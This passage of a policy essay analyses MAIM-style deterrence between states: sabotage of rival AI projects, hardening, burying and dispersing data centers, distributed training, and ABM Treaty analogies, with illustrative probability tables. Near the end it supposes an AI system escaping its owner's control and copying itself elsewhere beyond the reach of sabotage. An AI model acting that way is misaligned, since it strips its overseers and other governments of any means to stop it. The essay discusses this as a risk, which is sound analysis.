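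Delay could still be enough. A state six months behind might catch up during a six-month interruption, and Hendrycks and Khoja say they want to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until governments can agree on something more stable. But a threat to delay a project is much weaker than a threat to make it fail, especially when the prize is as large as MAIM's supporters believe.

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China could not rule out such a response if it disabled an American AI project by cyberattack, and a missile strike would be riskier still. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat as evidence that vague warnings deter. If they are right, the American warning should also deter some of the attacks on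 which MAIM relies.

Low-level sabotage might avoid this problem, but milder attacks are less likely to stop a determined developer. MAIM depends on sabotage that causes a serious setback without provoking a serious response, and it is unclear whether the United States and China could carry out such sabotage against each other.

Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose its independence or its standing as a great power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

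The estimate is one researcher's judgment, but it shows how quickly a chain of plausible steps becomes unlikely. It also sets a low bar for MAIM in one respect, because a six-month delay would satisfy Delaney's second condition. Keeping superintelligence from any single state for years would be much harder, and Delaney treats whether such an arrangement would last as a separate question that depends on verification.

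### A state that would rather lose its project than give it up

The sharpest objection to MAIM is that it gives a racing state little reason to stop voluntarily. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that stopping has "essentially the same costs" as being sabotaged (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja), since the state loses its program either way. Even a government that would probably be sabotaged might as well keep going, because it loses no more by trying.

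In a nuclear standoff, a government that waits can expect to survive, and one that strikes first and fails can expect devastation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike:

smallest prize = (cost of the attempt + chance of failure × harm from retaliation) ÷ chance of success

Deterrence depends mostly on the harm from retaliation. In a race to AGI, the paper argues, there is no credible second strike. A state that loses is dominated whether or not it tried to win, so waiting does not make it safer. This conclusion assumes that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone in every domain, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani dispute. But a government that accepted this assumption would see little reason for restraint.

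The same formula can describe a race under MAIM. The chance of success becomes the chance that sabotage fails, and the harm from retaliation becomes any penalty beyond losing the project. The table gives the smallest prize for which racing is worthwhile if the project itself costs 2.

| Chance that sabotage works | No penalty | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 14 | 104 |
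| 90% | 20 | 110 | 920 |
| 98% | 100 | 590 | 5,000 |

Suppose a confident government values superintelligence at 100 and has to spend 2 to pursue it. Sabotage that works 90% of the time would not deter it without a penalty, because the remaining 10% chance of winning is worth 10. Adding a penalty of 10 would deter it.

A government that fears its rival will win is harder to deter. If it values winning at 100, counts a rival's victory as a loss of 100, and thinks the rival has an 80% chance of winning unless the government wins first, then winning also removes an expected loss of 80. Winning is then worth 180 to the government, and it will race despite 90% reliable sabotage and a penalty of 10. Sabotage that worked 98% of the time would deter it with the same penalty. If sabotage worked only half the time, even a penalty of 100 would not be enough.

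The figures are invented, but they support Abecassis's argument that unreliable sabotage would push MAIM toward punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and greatly increase the danger of escalation. Sabotage is even less reliable if it has to be repeated. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success and the racing state can start over twice, the chance of stopping it all three times is only 73%.

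Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. They argue that threats aimed at a recursion could steer a racing state toward safer methods, and that early sabotage would show the state that its rivals were serious. The state would also have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If it ignored every warning and fortified its data centers, other governments would know that it intended to continue and could justify "sober next steps".

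The argument that the expense of protection discourages racing is weak if the protection works. Suppose protecting the project raises its cost from 2 to 10 and lowers the chance of successful sabotage from 90% to 50%. If successful sabotage carries a penalty of 10, the smallest prize that justifies racing falls from 110 to 30, so the state has more reason to race with protection than without it. The "sober next steps" are also vague. If milder measures have already failed, the remaining ones are likely to be close to war.

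A better reply to Rehman and colleagues is that a government may lose more by being sabotaged than by stopping. A government that avoided a recursion could keep its existing models and the commercial business that depends on them. If a rival destroyed a campus, the owner would lose that business too, because the same sites train models and serve customers. This loss would penalize the owner without any attack on unrelated targets. The reply works only if governments can distinguish a recursion from ordinary AI development, and Abecassis gives good reasons to think they would struggle to.

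MAIM could also reduce the fear that drives the race. A government that was confident it could disable its rival's project would have less reason to rush its own. The frightened government in the example would then value winning at closer to 100 than 180. This requires both sides to have reliable means of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

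Rehman and colleagues also object that threatening to sabotage another country's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage in response can be proportionate self-defense. They also suggest that such a bid could count as an act of war. Their reply is persuasive if a government has strong evidence that a rival is seeking dominance, but much less so if the rival is only training a better commercial model, and the two may look alike from outside. The sabotage would also be preventive, which makes it hard to defend in law.

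A scheme that lets governments attack on such uncertain evidence could encourage the behavior it is supposed to prevent. Rehman and colleagues warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's projects almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say the danger comes from the race itself, and that talks, inspections and an agreed escalation ladder would reduce it. They are right that rivals might attack one another even without a doctrine of sabotage. But organizing the threat also means preparing attacks and getting officials used to the idea, so it could make sabotage more likely in a confused crisis even if it made a deliberate race less likely.

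### What MAIM requires of compute

Every version of the scheme requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. Compute is vulnerable now because so much of it sits in a few large sites. If developers learned to train frontier models across many small sites, or moved their chips underground, the threat would no longer deter them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise against fortifying data centers. The comment defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states might agree to keep their compute centralized, and that one state could threaten to sabotage another's attempt to build a large underground data center. The threat would then apply during construction, long before anyone had trained a dangerous model there.

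In an essay for MIRI, Abecassis would move the threshold in the same direction for a different reason. Chip factories and large concentrations of compute are easier to monitor than a recursion, so Abecassis recommends setting the threshold there and forestalling advanced AI altogether. This would lose or delay other benefits from AI.

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite. Washington and Beijing would promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and the United States would also disperse, conceal and defend its own.

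Deliberate vulnerability also conflicts with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might build data centers in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into a project and disrupt it without missiles. But security weak enough to let in Chinese intelligence could also let in criminals. A project would have to allow sabotage by a few governments while keeping everyone else out, and no one has shown how to build one.

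## What hardening and dispersal do to an attacker's chances and costs

Owners who want to protect their compute can guard a campus, keep spare equipment, build underground, spread their chips over more sites or move away from cities. In the strike condition, these measures mainly change the chance that an attack succeeds (s), the share of the danger it removes (r) and its cost to the attacker (C). They do little to change how much harm a rival expects from the AI itself (q and D), unless the rival takes them as a sign of hostile plans.

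| Measure | Main effect | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Air defenses and drone screens | Lower s against small attacks | Raise C, because the attacker needs more weapons |
| Spare power and parts | Lower r, because the outage is shorter | Lower s if the attack is on the power supply |
| Burial | Lowers s | Raises C, because the attacker needs heavier weapons |
| More sites | Raises C, because the attack must be larger | Lowers s and r if the project can run on what is left |
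| Remote siting | Lowers C, because fewer civilians would die | May make the site easier to guard |

### Guarding a campus and keeping spares

Suppose a weapon has a 0.8 chance of disabling an undefended campus, and air defenses stop half of the weapons that arrive. One weapon then has only a 0.4 chance of success, but three fired together have a 0.78 chance. Needing three weapons instead of one is a serious obstacle for a militia with a few drones but a minor one for a great power. Similarly, screens over outdoor cooling equipment might catch a light drone but would not stop a missile. Hendrycks and colleagues state in *Superintelligence Strategy* that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

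Spare equipment helps mostly by speeding recovery after an attack. If a campus reopens in one month instead of six, its owner falls less far behind, so the attack does less to reduce the threat the owner poses. Backup generators can also keep a site running when the grid fails. In their Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars describe generators and uninterruptible power supplies as typical data center equipment.

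Some of the newest AI sites have no backup power for their AI chips. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company chose a location with a very reliable grid for its Fairwater campus in Atlanta so that it could forgo on-site generation and uninterruptible power supplies for the chips. This saved money and let the site open sooner. Microsoft expects power to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows for less than an hour of outages a year, but the grid's reliability in ordinary conditions is a poor guide to how it would hold up under attack.

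Spare chips are harder to justify. If a campus the size of Colossus 2 costs $47 billion, as estimated earlier, keeping spares for a tenth of its servers and networking equipment would tie up about $3 billion. A company could earn money by using those chips instead, so the reserve would probably need government support.

### Building underground

Burial protects the chips even when a weapon gets past the air defenses. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, burial would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. They give no source or calculation for either figure.

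Estimates for surface projects offer a partial check on the cost. Epoch AI calculates that 10 gigawatts of data centers would cost about $90 billion to build and $150 billion to fill with racks of chips. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports another Epoch AI projection, that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. A project on that scale would cost hundreds of billions of dollars even above ground, so the total in *Superintelligence Strategy* does not show how much burial would add.

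Burial makes the buildings more expensive but doesn't change the price of the chips. If it tripled the $90 billion construction cost, the cost of the whole project would rise 75%, from $240 billion to $420 billion. If it multiplied construction costs by five, the total would be $600 billion. Few companies could pay that, but a superpower might if it thought its survival was at stake.

Time is probably the greater obstacle. Stargate Abilene was to take about two years to build, so an underground equivalent might take six to ten. If compute at the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than a hundredfold in the four extra years that a six-year build would take. That pace may well not last, but an underground site designed today could still be far too small when it opened. Hendrycks and colleagues think increasing its number of chips tenfold would be prohibitively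 difficult.

Cooling would also be difficult. A rack at Microsoft's Fairwater sites uses about 140 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, and Microsoft says it removes the heat with one of the largest chiller plants in the world. An underground site of similar size would have to bring that heat to the surface and bring electricity down, so some of its essential equipment would remain exposed. The chips, the most expensive part, might survive an attack. Burial also doesn't protect a site from hackers or disloyal employees.

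The evidence supports the view that burying a frontier campus would be slow and expensive, but it doesn't show that burial is infeasible. The claim that burial takes three to five times as long needs an engineering study to support it.

### Training one model at several sites

Companies have begun to split training among data centers, mainly because they struggle to get enough power in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 among the models trained this way, though the distances involved are not public. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several buildings that were close together.

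Much of the newer work also joins buildings in one area. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* describes a cluster of about one gigawatt spread across many buildings in New Albany, Ohio, that has already trained some of Meta's Muse models. Colossus 2 now has 550,000 AI chips working together, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. These arrangements protect against a fire in one building. But the Gulf strikes disabled two availability zones in the UAE at the same time, which suggests that joining nearby buildings offers much less protection against a state with missiles or drones.

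Microsoft has gone further by connecting its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are an estimated 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the dedicated network uses 120,000 miles of fiber, some of it new and some repurposed from cables the company already owned. Microsoft says large training jobs are outgrowing single sites, but its announcement does not name a model it has trained across both campuses.

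In the standard method of training a model across several sites, each site keeps a complete copy of the model, and all of them combine their gradients after every batch. In Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run, this exchange has to finish within a quarter of a second to keep the delay below 5%. A signal needs only 24 milliseconds to cover the 4,800 kilometers of fiber, so the volume of data is a bigger problem than the distance. The model has 72 trillion weights, and sending their gradients in time requires 6 million gigabits per second between neighboring sites, which is 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

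Epoch AI puts the cost of this network at $410 million, with $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone had signed fiber deals "north of $10 billion". Those deals were for connecting Microsoft's data centers, while Epoch AI priced a single route. *GeoPipe* (2025), which tested training on 64 Huawei chips at three data centers, calls dedicated high-capacity networks impractical because of their cost and wasted capacity. But even $10 billion would add only about 4% to a $240 billion project, so the expense would be a much greater obstacle for a university or a small company than for Microsoft.

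A network like this spreads compute across sites but does not make the training run robust. If one site stops responding, the others have to wait until engineers remove it from the run. The remaining sites still have the weights, so they can resume, but more slowly.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports Google's tests of a method that lets the other sites keep working. The method divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model. At every step, each learner sends a small part of its copy to a central program, which merges the parts that have arrived and sends back the result. The program needs only one learner to respond, so the run can continue while others are down. A learner that recovers after a long failure copies the latest version of the model from another learner and rejoins.

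The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed roughly every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work. A conventional run that could drop failed chips and continue spent 58%, and one without that ability spent 27%. The models trained by the new method did about as well on tests as conventionally trained ones.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a real run in which Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing connections between data centers can largely provide that speed. The run was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In other tests, training continued after entire learners were lost.

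However, a frontier run under attack would be a much harder test. The simulated chips failed at random and came back, whereas a missile strike could disable several sites for months. Large runs now train models with trillions of weights, at least a hundred times as many as in Google's experiment. Miller (2026), in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training*, still described the method as research in July.

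Other researchers are less optimistic about letting sites work without waiting for one another. *GeoMesh* (2026) reports that an earlier method of this kind made perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, 11.7% worse for the same amount of training data. Google's method is different, so this result does not refute it. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) also argues for keeping training as close as possible to the standard method, and proposes network hardware to speed up the exchange of data.

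Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to link AI clusters in different regions, but that even optical networks cannot remove the delay that distance causes. On present evidence, the richest developers could run frontier training across a few distant sites if they accepted some delay and a lot of extra engineering. It is still unproven that such a run could continue after losing most of those sites.

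Sites dispersed in this way would still be conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the largest runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes splitting a 10-gigawatt run into ten blocks of about a gigawatt. Each block would be roughly as large as the biggest campuses of 2026. Developers could instead use more than a thousand tiny sites, but Epoch AI sees little advantage in that, except perhaps that the sites would be easier to hide.

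### How many sites have to fall

Suppose an attacker has a 0.80 chance of destroying any site it attacks, and each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the owner divides a project equally among five sites and the attacker strikes them all, the chance of destroying the whole project drops from 0.80 at a single site to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The chance of destroying at least four of the five sites is about 0.74.

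The protection therefore depends on how much compute the project needs to continue. The table shows the chance that an attack on every site stops the project.

| Share of compute needed to continue | One site | Five sites | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| One-fifth | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Two-fifths | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Three-fifths | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On average, the attacker destroys 80% of the compute however many sites there are. With one site, the owner has a 20% chance of losing nothing. With ten, it will almost certainly lose much of its compute but keep some. Dispersal therefore helps a project that can run on a tenth of its compute and hurts one that needs more than half.

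Continuing the run may also be very slow. Work that would have taken another 50 days takes 250 on a fifth of the compute, even if the surviving chips work as efficiently as before. The owner could speed it up by reassigning chips from other work. Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites so that it could move different kinds of AI work among them. A company with large serving capacity could therefore have more compute for an interrupted run than its surviving training sites alone provide.

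Assuming independence favors the defender. If every site had the same software flaw, an attack might work everywhere or nowhere. All five sites would then fall with a probability of 0.80, and dispersal would not have lowered s.

In the earlier example of the strike condition, with r = 0.3, D = 100 and C = 10, a strike with a 0.80 chance of success (s) is worthwhile when the attacker thinks its chance of suffering the harm, q, is above 0.42. If the project has five sites and can continue on one, s drops to 0.33, and a strike isn't worthwhile even for a government that is certain of the harm. If the project needs two of its five sites, s is 0.74 and the threshold for q rises only to 0.45.

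But an attack on five sites should cost more than an attack on one. If the larger attack doubles C to 20, the limit rises to 0.90. A project that needs a substantial part of its compute is protected mainly by the size of the attack required. The example also treats a strike as a complete failure if the project survives, but a government that wanted only a few months' delay might be content with destroying three sites.

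### A larger attack

An attacker can recover its chances by using more weapons. Two independent attempts on each site raise its chance of destroying that site from 0.80 to 0.96, and its chance of destroying all five is then 0.82. It therefore needs ten attempts to have about the same chance of success as one attempt against a single campus.

A great power may easily be able to spare ten weapons, but it would struggle to present an attack on five places as limited. Hendrycks and colleagues put a large-scale attack on many data centers at the top of their escalation ladder, above other physical attacks on AI sites. A government that saw missiles heading for five parts of its country would not know whether they were aimed only at computers, and might retaliate before it found out. Dispersal could therefore make an attack less tempting but more dangerous if it happened.

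Forcing a rival to plan a larger attack may not cost much. Wohlstetter's extra bomber bases cost far more than the missiles needed to destroy them, but AI companies need more data centers anyway, so dispersal adds only the cost of building them far apart. Epoch AI estimates that the network connecting them would be cheap. The extra permits, staff and engineering would cost more, though probably much less than burying the same amount of compute.

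### Other ways to attack

Protecting campuses may lead an attacker to choose another target. Suppose q is 0.6 and D is 100. Bombing a campus with s = 0.8, r = 0.3 and C = 10 is worth 14.4 − 10 = 4.4 to the attacker. A cyberattack with s = 0.4, r = 0.2 and C = 2 is worth 4.8 − 2 = 2.8, so the attacker prefers to bomb. If hardening cuts the bombing's chance of success to 0.4, bombing is worth −2.8 and the attacker turns to the cyberattack.

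The owner is better off in this example, because the expected setback to its project falls by two-thirds and nobody fires a missile. Other substitutes could be worse. Hendrycks and colleagues mention sabotage at chip factories and attacks on power plants. Destroying a chip factory could delay new campuses for years, including those of countries with no part in the dispute, but it would not stop a training run already under way. An attack on a power plant could also cut off homes and hospitals.

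Some campuses will have their own power supply. Vogt and Kollars describe a proposed 40,000-acre site in Utah with a dedicated gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station. Separating a campus from the public grid would reduce the harm to its neighbors from an attack on its power. Because such an attack would affect almost nobody else, separation might also lower C.

Employees are another possible target. Hendrycks and colleagues expect saboteurs to recruit or extort people who already have access, and these insiders could get past walls, air defenses and rock. Dispersal makes this problem worse if every new site needs its own trusted staff and has its own connections to protect. Spending on physical protection will therefore probably bring diminishing returns unless the owner also improves cybersecurity and staff vetting. Protecting data centers also would not prevent a rival from threatening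 something unrelated to AI.

### Moving campuses away from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger cities. According to Vogt and Kollars, developers already plan to put 67% of new American data centers in rural areas because energy is cheaper there.

The same remoteness could make a strike easier to order. A leader who expects few civilian deaths can expect less condemnation abroad and less pressure on the victim to retaliate. If this lowered C from 10 to 6 in the original single-campus example, the strike would be worthwhile once q exceeded 0.25 instead of 0.42. Supporters of MAIM may accept this, because it makes the threat of sabotage more believable. It is a drawback for an owner who only wants to avoid attack, although open land around a campus may make approaching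 drones easier to see and safer to shoot down.

Suppose moving a campus from near a city to a remote area would reduce the deaths from a strike on it from 400 to 20. If those were the only deaths, the move would save lives on average unless it made a strike more than 20 times as likely. But suppose every strike also had a 1% chance of starting a war that killed a million people. The expected deaths per strike would then be 10,400 near the city and 10,020 in the remote area, and the benefit of moving would disappear if it made a strike 4% more likely. The case for moving would be much stronger if a strike that killed fewer people were also less likely to lead to war. If the move cut that chance from 1% to 0.5%, the expected deaths per strike would fall to about 5,000, and a strike would have to become about twice as likely to cancel the gain.

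## Whether survivable compute strengthens or weakens deterrence

Hardening and dispersing compute can make an attack on it less likely to succeed, but strategists disagree about whether governments should want that. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, think protected data centers would remove the main check on a state that tries to dominate others through AI. Several RAND researchers think exposed data centers invite attack. Both groups appeal to Cold War history.

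The argument against survivable compute runs as follows:

1. A state will hold back from a bid for AI dominance if it expects rivals to disable its project in time.
2. Rivals can threaten this only while they can still damage the compute.
3. Fortified data centers would weaken that threat, much as missile defenses weaken the threat of nuclear retaliation.
4. Rivals who saw fortification coming, or merely heard rumors of it, would be alarmed and might act early.
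5. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar danger and preserved their mutual vulnerability through the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.
6. Governments should therefore agree not to fortify data centers.

The argument for survivable compute starts from the attacker's choice:

1. A state is more likely to attack a rival's AI project if it expects the attack to work at an acceptable cost.
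2. Survivable compute lowers the chance of success and raises the cost.
3. An owner whose project would survive can wait out a false alarm instead of rushing or striking first.
4. Peace between the superpowers rested on nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate.
5. AI will advance too gradually and unevenly for a protected project to give its owner sudden control over everyone else.
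6. The United States should therefore protect its AI industry, and both countries would be safer if China did the same.

MAIM is meant to deter a bid for dominance, while the RAND researchers mainly want to deter an attack. Survivable compute makes attacks easier to deter and bids for dominance harder to deter, so much of each argument could be true. Whether to protect compute depends largely on whether a protected AI project could give its owner lasting dominance. If it could, leaving compute exposed might be worth the risk of sabotage, but otherwise governments would be accepting that risk to prevent an outcome that wouldn't occur anyway.

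### What the ABM Treaty limited

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It let each country defend two areas against long-range missiles, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. Two years later they agreed to cut this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defenses around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota but shut the system down within months of completing it.

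The treaty barred either country from building a defense of its whole territory. It also banned interceptors at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It restricted large radars because they took years to build, and a country that already had them could have added interceptors fairly quickly.

The limits addressed the added incentive to strike first that partial defenses create. They also addressed the danger that each side would build more missiles in response to the other's defenses, with both spending more money and neither becoming safer.

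The treaty is a weaker precedent for leaving data centers exposed than it appears. It allowed each country to defend some of its missiles and set no limit on the strength of their silos, which both countries continued to reinforce. The treaty was meant to keep both countries vulnerable to retaliation, and protecting the weapons they would retaliate with served that purpose.

It was also fairly easy to accept. Neither government knew how to build a defense that would stop the other's full arsenal, so neither gave up much. A ban on burying frontier campuses might be similarly easy to accept today, because burial would be slow and expensive. A ban on dispersal would be much harder to accept, because companies already want to build in several regions to get enough power.

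In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing possible missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue states". The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. It did not lead to a Russian first strike, but the later American system was too small to stop a large Russian attack, so this is weak evidence about the effects of an effective shield. The withdrawal did contribute to competition in weapons. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear delivery systems as a response to the American decision.

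### AGI Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium

Frelinger and Mueller at RAND drew inspiration for their AGI Rideout strategy from the changes that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. The strategy would make the AI ecosystem more resilient, to deter conflict and protect American progress from disruption. It would also develop ways to counter adversaries' new AI-enabled military capabilities, which might otherwise lead to aggression.

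*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned critique on a blog, lists hardening, redundancy, dispersal and protection for personnel among the measures in Frelinger and Mueller's strategy. It also describes a new intelligence center to monitor foreign AI and a new agency to speed up countermeasures. These details are second-hand and less certain than the strategy's general aims. The critique objects that Frelinger and Mueller call the strategy relatively cheap without showing that it is. This objection is stronger against burying new campuses, which could add hundreds of billions of dollars to their cost, than against placing them farther apart, which might add little.

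The strategy's emphasis on countermeasures matters because a state can protect its nuclear deterrent instead of keeping its rival's data centers exposed. For example, Fearon suggests in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. He credits this idea to Andrew Lim. He also suggests that if AI greatly improved missile defenses, a country could add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or use underwater drones to carry bombs toward enemy ports.

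Some of these countermeasures would create new dangers. A missile that needs no contact after launch is harder for an enemy to hijack, but its owner can't correct a mistake. Smuggling bombs into a rival's country in advance would be even more dangerous. Still, if a state could secure its deterrent in time and at an acceptable cost, a rival's hardened campus would be much less threatening.

Mazarr sets out a broader alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

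- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, offer some transparency, and cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- The United States would gather as much intelligence as it could about foreign AI, including signs of misuse or loss of control, and improve its ability to attribute attacks.
- It would keep investing in AI research and in the use of AI across society, so that it did not fall decisively behind.
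- It would protect its AI infrastructure and prepare the rest of society for disruption, with better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and plans for working when systems fail.

The last part is the center of the strategy because Mazarr expects many separate AI dangers, such as an individual trying to make a lethal pathogen or a model that causes harm on its own, instead of one sudden shift in power. Bombing a rival's campus would do little against most of these. Better cybersecurity and disaster recovery would be useful even if China never considered an attack.

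Mazarr wants resilience to preserve a country's ability to retaliate with a wide range of tools, much as survivable missiles did. Nuclear weapons already let a country retaliate after a major attack, with or without data centers. Survivable compute adds more in a smaller conflict, where a nuclear threat would be hard to believe. A country that kept its cyber defenses running after sabotage could respond in proportion or choose not to respond.

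Mazarr's plan would also have the United States learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding parts of its own. If China did the same, each government would know less about the other and would have to rely more on the other's promise not to attack. The ABM Treaty avoided this problem by forbidding the United States and the Soviet Union to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal things to defeat them. Dispersed campuses that remained visible would fit Mazarr's aims better than secret ones.

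### A silo or a shield

In Mazarr's argument, a hardened campus is similar to a hardened silo, which protects the means of retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues instead liken it to a missile shield, which protects an aggressor from retaliation.

Neither comparison is exact. A data center campus does not retaliate, so protecting it preserves a deterrent only if the armed forces need its compute to fight or to defend their networks. A campus also does not stop incoming missiles, and burying an American one would not change which American cities China's long-range missiles could reach.

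The shield comparison works better if states deter each other by threatening AI projects. Under MAIM, sabotage takes the place of retaliatory missiles, and thick walls make sabotage less effective. But this assumes that governments already rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain each other. If they rely on nuclear weapons, a hardened campus weakens deterrence only later, and only if its AI helps produce something that can defeat those weapons. That would require a very capable model, a successful weapons program and a rival that failed to respond in time.

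A uranium enrichment plant may be a closer comparison than either. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and putting them under a mountain protects both activities. However, inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. A computing campus produces nothing so easy to measure, so an outsider would have more trouble telling a commercial model from one built as part of a bid for dominance.

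### Four cases

The effect of survivable compute depends on who has it and what it can do after an attack.

| | It supports ordinary economic and defensive use | It supports a bid for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have it | Neither gains much by striking | Attacks on compute rarely pay, but neither side can stop the other's project |
| One side has it | The exposed side gains little by striking, while the protected side may gain more | The exposed side may have to choose between giving way and a wider attack |

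Protecting compute is most clearly stabilizing when both sides do it and use the surviving compute for ordinary purposes. Banks, hospitals and cyber defenses keep working after an attack, so an attacker achieves little and a victim has time to find out what happened. In the earlier game between two AI projects, survivable compute on both sides raised the threshold for striking from 0.33 to 0.80. This case resembles one in which both sides keep their bombers in shelters. MAIM's supporters have little reason to object to this kind of protection, because neither government is using the compute to seek dominance.

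Now suppose that, in the same game, only A's compute is survivable. As before, a side that strikes alone loses 2. B loses 10 if only A strikes and 9.5 if both strike, because B's attack barely slows A. A loses 5 if only B strikes and 3 if both strike, because A's attack stops B's project.

| Compute that would survive | A's threshold for striking | B's threshold for striking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 0.33 | 0.33 |
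| A's only | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Both sides' | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In this example, A is more tempted to strike first than B, even though B is the exposed side. A can disable B's project and keep its own, while B would achieve little by striking. A is still less likely to strike than when both sides were exposed, and it becomes even less likely to strike if B also protects its compute. Frelinger and Mueller's proposal concerns American resilience, but if the game is a fair guide, the United States would also gain something from Chinese resilience.

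That result assumes compute is put to ordinary use, so B is not trying to stop a project that threatens its survival, and neither country gains anything extra from being the only one with working compute. If that gain were large enough, A would want to attack whether or not it feared B.

One-sided protection is most dangerous when it protects a bid for dominance. Suppose B thinks A's project could be decisive (D = 100). Because the project depends on one campus, B thinks a successful attack would remove 80% of the danger (r = 0.8). If the campus is exposed, a limited attack has an 80% chance of success, and B would lose 10 by attacking. The attack is worthwhile if B thinks the probability of harm, q, is above about 0.16.

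Now suppose A hardens the campus so well that a limited attack has only a 10% chance of success. That attack is never worthwhile for B, even if B is certain of the harm. B could still launch a much larger attack, with a 50% chance of success and a cost of 30, and would do so if q were above 0.75.

In this example, hardening prevents an attack when q is between 0.16 and 0.75. Above 0.75, it turns a limited attack into a larger one. The shield analogy is strongest here, because A's protection leaves B with fewer choices just when B is most afraid. Whether hardening makes war more or less dangerous overall depends on how often a government would be that afraid. If RAND's low estimate of the risk of preventive war is right, hardening would prevent attacks more often than it enlarged them.

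When both sides can protect the compute they are using to seek dominance, attacking it is unattractive, but the race continues. Each government knows it can't stop the other, so it has more reason to hurry. First-strike stability might therefore improve while arms-race stability gets worse. One reassurance is that each side's own project would also survive. A country that falls behind may still catch up if it can keep working, but probably can't if its project has just been destroyed.

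That reassurance would fail if AI began to improve itself very quickly. *Analytical Evaluation Report* objects that riding out the transition might then only delay a country's strategic irrelevance. This is a serious objection to any plan based only on resilience. If two protected projects started six months apart, the first might make several years' worth of progress before the second reached the same stage. Mazarr thinks this is unlikely, because discoveries need validation and new products need factories. Mueller, in the 2025 collection, similarly expected countries to need more than a few years to integrate AGI into their economies and armed forces. If they are right, the second country would have time to respond.

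When both sides protect their compute, outsiders also have a harder time stopping an AI system that escapes its owner's control. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that this danger would worry even the owner's allies. If the system were running on an exposed campus, another government could destroy the chips as a last resort. If the campus were buried, that government would have to trust the owner to turn them off. Sabotage would be unreliable even against an exposed campus, because the system might already have copied itself elsewhere, but survivable compute would make it less reliable still. Mazarr's plan for intelligence and cooperation on shared dangers would help only if the owner recognized the problem and admitted it.

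### When the same chips serve both purposes

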